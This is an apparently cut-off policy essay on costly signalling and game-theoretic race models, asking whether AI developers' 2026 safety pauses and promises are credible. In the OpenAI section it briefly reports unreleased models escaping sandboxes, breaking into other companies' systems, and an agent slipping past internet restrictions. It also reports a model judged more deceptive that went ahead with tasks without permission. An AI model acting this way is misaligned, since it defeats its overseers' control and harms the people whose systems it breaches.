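Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can sink costs by spending money it cannot recover, for example to mobilize troops. Or it can tie its hands, usually by making a public commitment that its own citizens will punish it for breaking. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. He was puzzled that real governments do not always behave this way.

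A developer that has already delayed a training run has taken a mostly sunk loss, since it cannot get the time back. That loss can show what the firm wants now. A public promise to wait before using its next model can also give the firm a reason to behave well later, even if its wishes change, as long as somebody would notice and punish a breach.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and added two more kinds of cost. A firm incurs instalment costs over time, for instance by continuing to verify its systems or account for its chips. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, as with research into interpretable models. One of the report's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable. The report classed the lost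 head start as an instalment cost.

The fourfold division comes from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which also tested how people respond to each kind. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatens war over territory. The country's signal cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

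| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low level, sunk costs, tied hands and instalments were no more convincing than no cost at all. Ratings fell slightly, though this could be chance. Large sunk costs and tightly tied hands raised credibility. Only reducible costs raised it at both levels, perhaps because participants could see that the country would get its money back by doing what it had said it would.

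This suggests that a rich developer may struggle to win trust with a token sacrifice. The comparison is loose, because the participants were judging threats by unnamed countries, whereas a company that promises restraint is trying to reassure people.

The experiment also doesn't show whether people judge a sacrifice by its absolute size or by its share of the giver's means. Quek told participants how costly each signal was, so they did not have to decide whether to see $200 million from Anthropic as a large sum or as a small share (0.3%) of its revenue. Many people judge charity by the giver's means, as in the Gospel story of the widow's mite, where a poor widow's two small coins count for more than the large gifts of the rich. That intuition is closer to signalling theory than judging by absolute size is. A test that varied both the giver's wealth and the size of the gift would be more useful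 here. If large sums impress audiences regardless of the giver's wealth, the leader can buy a good reputation with money that a careless leader would spend just as readily.

Patell and Guest (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs are a poor signal here because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from being left alone until its AI is ready. It will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would, and then do as it likes. In the terms used for L and F, *V* is so large for the careless type that no restriction a state could bear would outweigh it.

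Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, since a loss that matters to a state today may be trivial once the state has become far more powerful. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the state was sincere when it made the promise but its leaders or their aims have since changed. One of their more promising remedies is an escrow, in which the state hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its promise. The assets would have to be worth more than the prize.

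Both problems apply to an AI developer that expects to dominate its industry, but probably in a milder form. Even with the best model, a company would still be subject to courts and a government. It therefore stands to gain less from dominance than a state does, and a sacrifice it can bear is more likely to reveal something about its intentions.

Anthropic's history is a test of how firmly a public promise binds a developer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy, arguing that the risk depends on every frontier developer and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. Customers do not seem to have minded much. By August, its annualised revenue was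 more than seven times what it had been at the end of 2025, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Anthropic may have lost some trust elsewhere, but customers who do not punish a company for rewriting a promise cannot do much to make its next one believable.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI was the first leading developer in 2026 to announce a substantial slowdown. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. Smaller training runs continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier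 AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

The Insider reported in *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun or would end. Without those dates, outsiders could not estimate its total cost to the company.

The pause also followed the Hugging Face break-in. Even a careless firm would want to stop its models from breaking into other companies, if only to avoid lawsuits, so it might well have paused for two weeks too. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, which the companies disclosed between July 30 and September 18. Google's happened in May, and Google disclosed it only after a newspaper asked. Since developers responded differently to similar break-ins, OpenAI's pause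 is still some evidence of care.

In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions to consult a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission.

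Sam Altman described OpenAI's decision to give up a finished model as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If he was right, a careless firm would have cancelled it too. The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and still had a new model to sell.

OpenAI's shortage of computing power also makes its talk of a pause harder to interpret. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. At the time, the company had so little spare capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A firm that is turning customers away can immediately use idle research chips to serve them, so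 it gives up less by pausing, whether or not it cares about safety. The shortage does not prove that Altman had this in mind, but the same offer would have been more convincing from a company with chips to spare.

Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up first. He thought Anthropic could accept this because it was clearly ahead. The delay would have been good for safety, but a weaker signal of Anthropic's intentions, because the exception would have protected the company from most of the harm of waiting.

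### A resignation and a complaint

The clearest personal sacrifice of the autumn came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and resigned in September. Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Coxon left without any of his Anthropic shares. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at the company for four months and that the shares would have become his after six.

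Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believed his warnings about AI and was not using them to advertise its power, as critics often say of such warnings. If he had not believed them, he would have had strong reason to stay for another two months. Mills points out that researchers who had left Google over safety had worked there for years and presumably already owned their shares. Coxon still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he held shares, but he criticized OpenAI as well.

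Coxon's sacrifice is much weaker evidence about Anthropic than about his own sincerity. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. But a sincere employee can be wrong about the danger, and a company can employ many sincere people without being willing to make the same sacrifice.

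Days later Amodei published his first call for pacing, and other chief executives endorsed it. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the executives' companies had named an upcoming model that it would delay as a result, or said whether slowing down meant a week of extra testing or six months between generations. Vance, the US vice president, said the companies' requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

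The complaint was a little harsh, since TechRadar also reported that Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. But it was right about the endorsements. A careful chief executive and a careless one could both call for a slower industry without giving anything up, so observers should have learned almost nothing from the statements.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

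Anthropic answered part of this complaint on November 30. It said it had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new frontier models.

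Amodei said that no security incident, actual or suspected, had prompted Anthropic's delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of a firm's intentions than OpenAI's August pause, because a careless firm would have had less reason to delay without an incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

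These figures measure how much time the world gains, not what Anthropic loses. A late model might drive away customers even if Anthropic's research had barely slowed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If a rival is three months behind, Anthropic could lose half of the period in which it has the best model on the market. But if its research falls behind by only two or three days, it keeps nearly all of its technical lead.

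Anthropic also benefited from the delay. According to Reuters, Amodei said it had let the company move more people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A careless firm would want many of those fixes too, since it also has models worth stealing, so this benefit narrows the difference in burden between the two kinds of firm.

The 14-day wait is probably the better signal in the long run. It delays Anthropic again with each new model, losing the company seven days of progress each time if the new model makes research twice as fast. But Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and outsiders cannot easily see which model its researchers are using. Reuters contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. A firm that waits alone does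 lose more than one that waits together with its rivals, so Amodei can sincerely want the longer wait and still choose the shorter one, but a careless firm would also have chosen the shorter one.

As a rough guess, a careless company of Anthropic's size might have been half as likely as a careful one to take all these steps without an incident forcing it to. If so, an observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic is careful should now be 67% confident.

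Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. This can spread good habits through an industry, but it also gives careless firms a reason to spend money on seeming careful, and they will spend more as the benefit grows.

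Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed by Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways that are not obvious. He also suspects that some job candidates mention a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other employers about how much recruits care about it.

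### The stock market reading

A less flattering explanation for the timing is that Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting themselves to investors as frighteningly powerful but responsible enough to be safe. In June, Anthropic published a report arguing that the world should preserve the option to slow AI down. It had filed to go public three days earlier, as NineTwoThree noted on its company blog, and The Executive Brief reported that critics called the proposal cover for the listing. OpenAI was also preparing to list in the United States when it slowed its training in August, according to The Insider.

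An upcoming public listing weakens the evidence from a company's restraint, even if nobody can prove a motive. The listing raises the reward for seeming careful, so a careless firm will accept a more burdensome restriction than it otherwise would. Anthropic's June proposal involved little sacrifice in any case, since the company would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same.

The November measures fit this explanation less well. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. A company that wanted to use its restraint to sell shares would presumably have announced it before the sale. A critic could reply that Anthropic kept quiet because it feared investors would dislike the delay. But that would mean the delay looked expensive, and a sceptic should want to see a company accept expensive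 restrictions.

Investors did not seem to dislike Anthropic's announcement. The shares rose by 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to WPXI, after dipping below their offer price of $83 the week before. A single day's movement in a newly listed share is poor evidence, and traders may have been responding to other news. Still, the rise gives observers some reason to think that Anthropic's sacrifice was smaller than it sounded.

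The listing may also make future promises somewhat more believable. Shareholders in a public company can sue over false statements that affect the price of their shares. If Anthropic quietly resumed pretraining in December after telling investors it would wait until January, it could face an expensive lawsuit as well as embarrassment. The threat of a lawsuit constrains the company only as far as the promise is specific, which is another reason to prefer a delay with a date to a general call for a slower industry.

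## Whether a leading firm would keep its promise: models of the race

The threat of a lawsuit is one reason for a firm to keep a promise it regrets. The firm would have a stronger reason if keeping the promise were still in its interest. If even a selfish firm would choose to slow down when the time came, observers could believe the promise without knowing anything about the firm's motives.

Game theorists have built several models of such races. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest to the 2026 debate and appeared twelve days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. It examines when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without any government making them.

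### A race against a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest it can go, and may change it at any time. A firm's capability, *A*, is the sum of its progress so far, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, *X*, represents the state of safety research or society's preparations. It rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so firms can advance faster than the threshold or slow down to let it catch up.

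A disaster can happen at any moment while the frontier is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. The hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the frontier exceeds the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead. If development pauses while the frontier is above the threshold, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

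Until a disaster, firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ), where *j* is its rival. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. They care only about profit, discounted at rate *r*. A firm that also cared about the harm a disaster would do to others would find it easier to slow down, so the model is a fairly hard test of whether a firm would keep its promise.

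Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at top speed forever. In the pacing profile, a firm's speed depends on its position. A follower races until it catches up. The leader chooses the best moment to stop racing and then lets the follower catch up, pausing if the frontier is above the threshold and moving with the threshold at speed *g* if the frontier is on it. Once the firms are tied, both race if they are below the threshold, move with it at speed *g* when they are on it, and pause if they have gone a little past it.

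The pacing profile is therefore unequal by design, with the leader giving up its entire lead and the follower giving up nothing until it catches up. Amodei's waiting period would work much the same way if it covers only models that advance the frontier. The leader needs to expect that the follower will accept the same restriction once it catches up, but doesn't need the follower to accept it today.

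### How dangerous the race has to be

A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm could earn more by changing only its own behaviour, whatever position the two have reached. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the true hazard. There are three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do firms tied on the threshold pace forever.
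- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, inclusive, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

An example with invented numbers shows where the cutoffs come from. Time is in years, with *r* = 0.10, *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.04. We assume that both firms start at the threshold and that the hazard is the same at any distance above it, so the hazard equals the effective hazard.

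If both firms pace, their profits grow at 2% a year without risk. At a discount rate of 10%, each firm's profits are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times its current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at 4% a year but a disaster may end them at any moment, so they are worth 1/(0.06 + hazard) times current annual profit. Pacing together is therefore worth more when the hazard exceeds 0.02, or about a 2% chance of disaster a year.

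This comparison gives the lower cutoff, but it is between two things the firms do together, so no firm can choose between them alone. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a different payoff, which depends on *α* and *β* separately. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.06, a leader so far ahead that the follower never catches up would get 1/(*r* + *β* − *gα*), or 9.1, from pacing alone.

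| Hazard a year | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, follower keeps racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Racing |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 1%, a firm on the threshold can always get at least 14.3 by racing, because its rival cannot go any faster, so it will not accept 12.5. At 6%, a leader does better by slowing down even if the follower never does. This becomes true above the upper cutoff, a hazard of 5%. A leader with a shorter lead could slow down only until the follower caught up and then race again, but that too is better than racing throughout only when the hazard is above 5%.

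In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but each should race if it expects the other to. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that trusts its rival to pace wants to pace too. A believable promise can therefore change what the rival does, while an unbelievable one leaves both firms racing even though they would prefer not to. The theory cannot predict which equilibrium the firms will reach, which is one reason to look at how people and AI systems play race games in experiments.

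The middle region is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to the other. In the example it runs from 2% to 5%. If *β* were only 0.02 and *α* 0.06, pacing together would still become worthwhile at 2%, but racing would stop being an equilibrium at 3%. Fierce commercial rivalry can therefore do harm by making each firm more afraid of pacing alone, even if it doesn't make pacing together unattractive.

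Slowing down alone may not cost a leader much, however. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. The loss is only 1.5%, though it would be larger with other parameter values.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs would halve, to 1% and 2.5%, because firms that keep to the threshold would give up less speed. Patience helps only if the hazard rises with distance, because an impatient firm gives less weight to the greater dangers later in a race. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs, so investor pressure for quick profits would not by itself make pacing firms race.

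### When the leader would rather not wait

The pacing profile does not always lead to pacing. Suppose two tied firms are already above the threshold and the hazard is 3%. If they pause, they remain in danger until safety catches up, and their profits do not grow in the meantime. With the numbers above, pausing is worth more than racing only if the wait is shorter than about 2.6 years. Firms so far past the threshold that the wait would be longer keep racing. At a hazard of 6%, they would accept a wait of almost seven years. A promise to pause "if things get dangerous" can thus become harder to keep the longer the firm puts off pausing.

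A long lead has a similar effect. Suppose a leader is on the threshold and the follower would need six months at top speed to reach its current position. If the leader keeps moving at half speed, the follower draws level in a year, and after that both firms pace. With a hazard of 3%, letting the follower catch up in this way is worth 12.1 to the leader, and racing is worth 11.1. But if the follower were more than about 2.4 years behind, the leader would race, because it would have to wait too long for the follower's restraint and would lose too much of its advantage in the meantime.

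In the middle region, a leader with a close rival is more likely to keep its promise than one far ahead. The follower also has a reason to keep racing, because slowing down would make waiting less attractive to the leader. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces regardless of how long its lead is.

If the hazard rises gradually, a leader above the threshold may do best by racing a little further before it stops. This makes its sincerity hard to judge, because until it pauses, a leader that intends to stop soon looks the same as one that never will.

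### Hidden progress

In the basic version, each firm sees its rival's capability at all times. But developers use models internally before the public sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. A model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag.

Suppose both firms promise to pace, and to race forever if they discover the other has cheated. A cheater can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then it is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead, and it keeps that lead because the rival can go no faster than the cheater. A longer lag increases the lead and delays the punishment, so cheating becomes more tempting.

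Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is possible at every lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough, and the longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard. In the worked example, the firms could tolerate a lag of 4.8 years at a hazard of 3%, but only about five months at 2.1%, just above the point where pacing becomes worthwhile. Transparency therefore matters most when the firms are close to indifferent between pacing and racing. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

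The assumption that a hidden model is harmless looks wrong after the break-ins of 2026, some of which involved unreleased models. If internal models are dangerous too, a cheater would face a disaster sooner, which should make cheating somewhat less attractive. Shortening the lag would still be worthwhile, for example with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access.

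### A richer or more careless follower

All of these results are for firms that differ only in their current position. Real followers may have more money, more chips or less concern for safety than the leader, and these differences do not all have the same effect.

A firm's choices depend on how much faster its profits would grow if it raced, not on its revenue alone. If a firm earns thirty times as much as its rival but its profits respond to progress in the same proportions, every value in the table is thirty times as large and the firm makes the same choices. Fudenberg and Koh also allow each firm to have its own profit function, with the hazard never rising above the upper cutoff. Tied firms can then sustain pacing only if each of them prefers it to racing together at every capability they will pass through, so the firm with more to gain from speed can prevent pacing. If racing would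 make the follower's profits grow by 8% a year instead of 4%, the follower would want to pace only at a hazard above 4%, so it would be unwilling at 3% even though the leader would be willing.

A small developer might have few customers but be able to win many with a better model. Pausing would lose it little money today, so the burden would look small in its accounts, but it would also give up unusually fast growth. A rule that scales each firm's burden to its current revenue would not account for that lost growth.

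A follower with a higher top speed is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same maximum, so a racing leader can never lose its lead. Suppose the follower has more computing power and a top speed of 1.5. Once it has caught up, racing would make its profits grow by 9% a year (1.5*α* − *β*) even if the other firm immediately raced too. Racing would then be worth 1/(0.01 + hazard) to the follower, which is more than the 12.5 from pacing unless the hazard is above 7%. The original leader could still threaten to race, but the threat would be much weaker because it could no longer keep up. The leader would therefore be unwise to give up its lead for a promise that the follower will have little reason to keep.

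A very weak follower causes the opposite difficulty. If its top speed is below *g*, it never catches a leader that is pacing, but it also won't slow down in return if the leader does. The leader would therefore pace only if the hazard were above 5%, the same as if it had to act alone. Between 2% and 5%, someone other than the follower, in practice probably a government, would have to give the leader a reason to slow down.

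Even when firms have identical resources, a follower with no ill intent may choose to race because it underestimates the hazard. If the hazard is 3% but the follower believes it is 1.5%, it values racing at 13.3 and will not pace after catching up. A leader that knows this should expect to give up its lead and end up in a race anyway.

The assumption that only the frontier creates risk also makes the leader's promise look more credible. The break-ins of 2026 involved several companies' models, so the danger did not come only from whichever firm was ahead. Under that assumption, a leader facing a hazard of 6% would pace alone. If the follower causes two percentage points of that hazard, however, pacing alone is worth only 1/(0.11 + 0.02), or 7.7, because the follower's part of the danger remains. Racing is still worth 8.3, so the leader races. Exempting followers from restrictions therefore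 keeps the leader's promise credible only if their models are less dangerous.

### Races with a finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete forever. In most earlier models, the race has a winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) was the first of these. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

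When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6. The leader will be as safe as its lead allows, so a promise to be safer than that isn't credible.

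In this model a long lead makes the leader safer, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it could make the leader race. A team that only has to arrive first can use any spare lead for precautions, but a firm whose profits keep growing with its capability has no spare lead. The AI industry resembles both models. Amodei's fear of losing customers to a rival that is a few months behind fits Fudenberg and Koh's, while the idea that the first company to automate AI research will dominate fits a race to arrive first. In that kind of race, a rule that narrows the leader's lead without also binding the followers would use up the margin that allows the leader to take precautions.

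Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that information about teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. Suppose that capability ranges from 0 to 1, so that a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as by moving from the lowest capability to the highest. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows all of them. Adding teams increases the risk, and with five teams the figures are 80% and 83%.

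This depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption by adding a measure of decisiveness, *m*. The chance of winning rises smoothly with a team's advantage, and more steeply if *m* is high. An advantage of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 99% if *m* is 10.

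Information about rivals' capabilities then has two effects. Rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, while those who discover they are close cut corners. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, so in other races public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote about states, and gave the first atomic bomb as an example of a race in which uncertainty about a rival encouraged speed. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

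For safety commitments, the case for openness is stronger than either of these models suggests. Players in those models choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to a rival that cheats, so information can help them only by revealing who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also use information to detect a broken promise. Revealing whether a firm has kept to an agreed speed might provide most of this benefit without disclosing exactly how capable its models are.

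Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case in which the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because each side's precautions protect both, so each has a reason to leave them to the other. This is another argument against exempting followers from safety procedures just because they are unlikely to win.

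A follower's distance from the leader can also affect whether it takes risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can gamble by deploying a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not gamble unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it may gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. In this case, the risk falls if the follower catches up.

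Whether a leader should let a follower catch up therefore depends on the follower. Giving up the lead can make both sides safer when the follower is a bitter and capable rival, but it may start a contest that would not otherwise have happened when the follower is friendlier or much weaker. The leader may also be able to persuade the follower to leave the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarizes earlier work by Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is not too closely matched benefits from sharing some of its technology if the follower drops out in return. Such an agreement is very different from an equal-action rule, because the leader shares knowledge while the follower stops competing.

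### Whether one firm's restraint spreads

Two economic models from 2026 deal with industries of several firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to lead to catastrophe when it arrives.

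When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a catastrophe appears in every firm's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe deters no firm. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result because a leader in their model can lower the risk by slowing down. A firm that thinks its rivals will cause the catastrophe anyway has no such reason to keep its promise.

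In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they have opposite effects on its safety in small and large industries. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work. Capping research compute in a small industry might therefore make AGI less safe, at least if the cap also reduced safety research. The AI Futures Project's proposal avoids some of this danger by reserving a separate share of compute for safety.

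In the model, the leader also has a selfish reason to make a promise. According to the University of Chicago article, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. This is the most encouraging result for a firm that acts first, but other models differ on it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of acting alone with acting together. In its model, three identical developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI and ends when AI outperforms top human experts in every field. Gan takes much of the scenario from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, in which developers at full speed finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures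 are inputs to the model, not forecasts.

A developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 points come from the developer's preference for earlier profits. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. A rule that binds all three developers equally removes the last two parts, because no developer gains a head start and the industry as a whole counts all of the hazard. A month's delay then has to remove only 0.25 points.

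| | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One cuts research to 0.06% | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one developer nearly stops its capability research, it achieves 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if every developer were bound by it, slightly less than its one-third share of the industry. The others slow down, but still spend more than a third of their compute on the race. They barely respond to milder restraint, and can even speed up in response to slight restraint if the prize for winning is small enough compared with what every surviving developer keeps.

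A leader's restraint makes its competitors slow down in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and may do so in Gan's, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, the follower races until it has caught up. Basing a promise on any one of these responses would be risky for a leader. The safest assumption is probably that a large and visible sacrifice will lead rivals to show some restraint, but much less than a common rule would.

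Gan also finds that a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not last, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, because developers in the model choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of punishment can sustain pacing. The White House accord has a more basic weakness in Gan's calculation because it does not limit speed. Even if it led every developer to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, they would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

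Commercial rivalry's share of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule depends on the order of the calculation. Removing rivalry first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after making each developer count all the risk it creates closes 39%. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, they fall to 69% and 20%. Rivalry therefore explains much of the gap in the more dangerous scenario, but making developers count the risks they create would also help a great deal.

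The developers in Gan's model are identical, so it cannot show whether the strongest should slow down more than the rest. It does suggest requiring every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, which would burden real developers very unequally. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own discoveries, so in the model they would slow down to the pace of the common rule without any limit on their research. In practice, developers would keep some findings back, and foreign rivals would read the rest. The leader would also have by far the most to publish, so a rule worded the same for everyone would make it give up its lead.

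## Promises that depend on rivals, and how they are checked

In most of these models, a firm's decision to slow down depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Several AI developers have likewise written conditional commitments into their safety policies. These commitments bind a firm only if, or only as long as, its rivals do something comparable.

A firm can make its safety promises depend on its rivals in two ways. Under an exit clause, it promises strong safeguards but may weaken them if a rival lacks strong safeguards. Under a matching clause, it promises modest safeguards and agrees to strengthen them when its rivals do. If all firms knew exactly how careful the others were, the two clauses would lead to much the same behaviour. But developers keep many of their safeguards secret, so a firm is usually unsure how careful its rivals are. While unsure, it keeps its strong safeguards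 under an exit clause but only its modest ones under a matching clause.

Exit clauses and matching clauses both let one firm change another's burden. A careless follower reduces the leader's burden if the leader has an exit clause, and a careful follower increases it if the leader has a matching clause. The firm that would bear the burden normally also decides whether the clause's condition has been met.

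### Anthropic's policy since 2023

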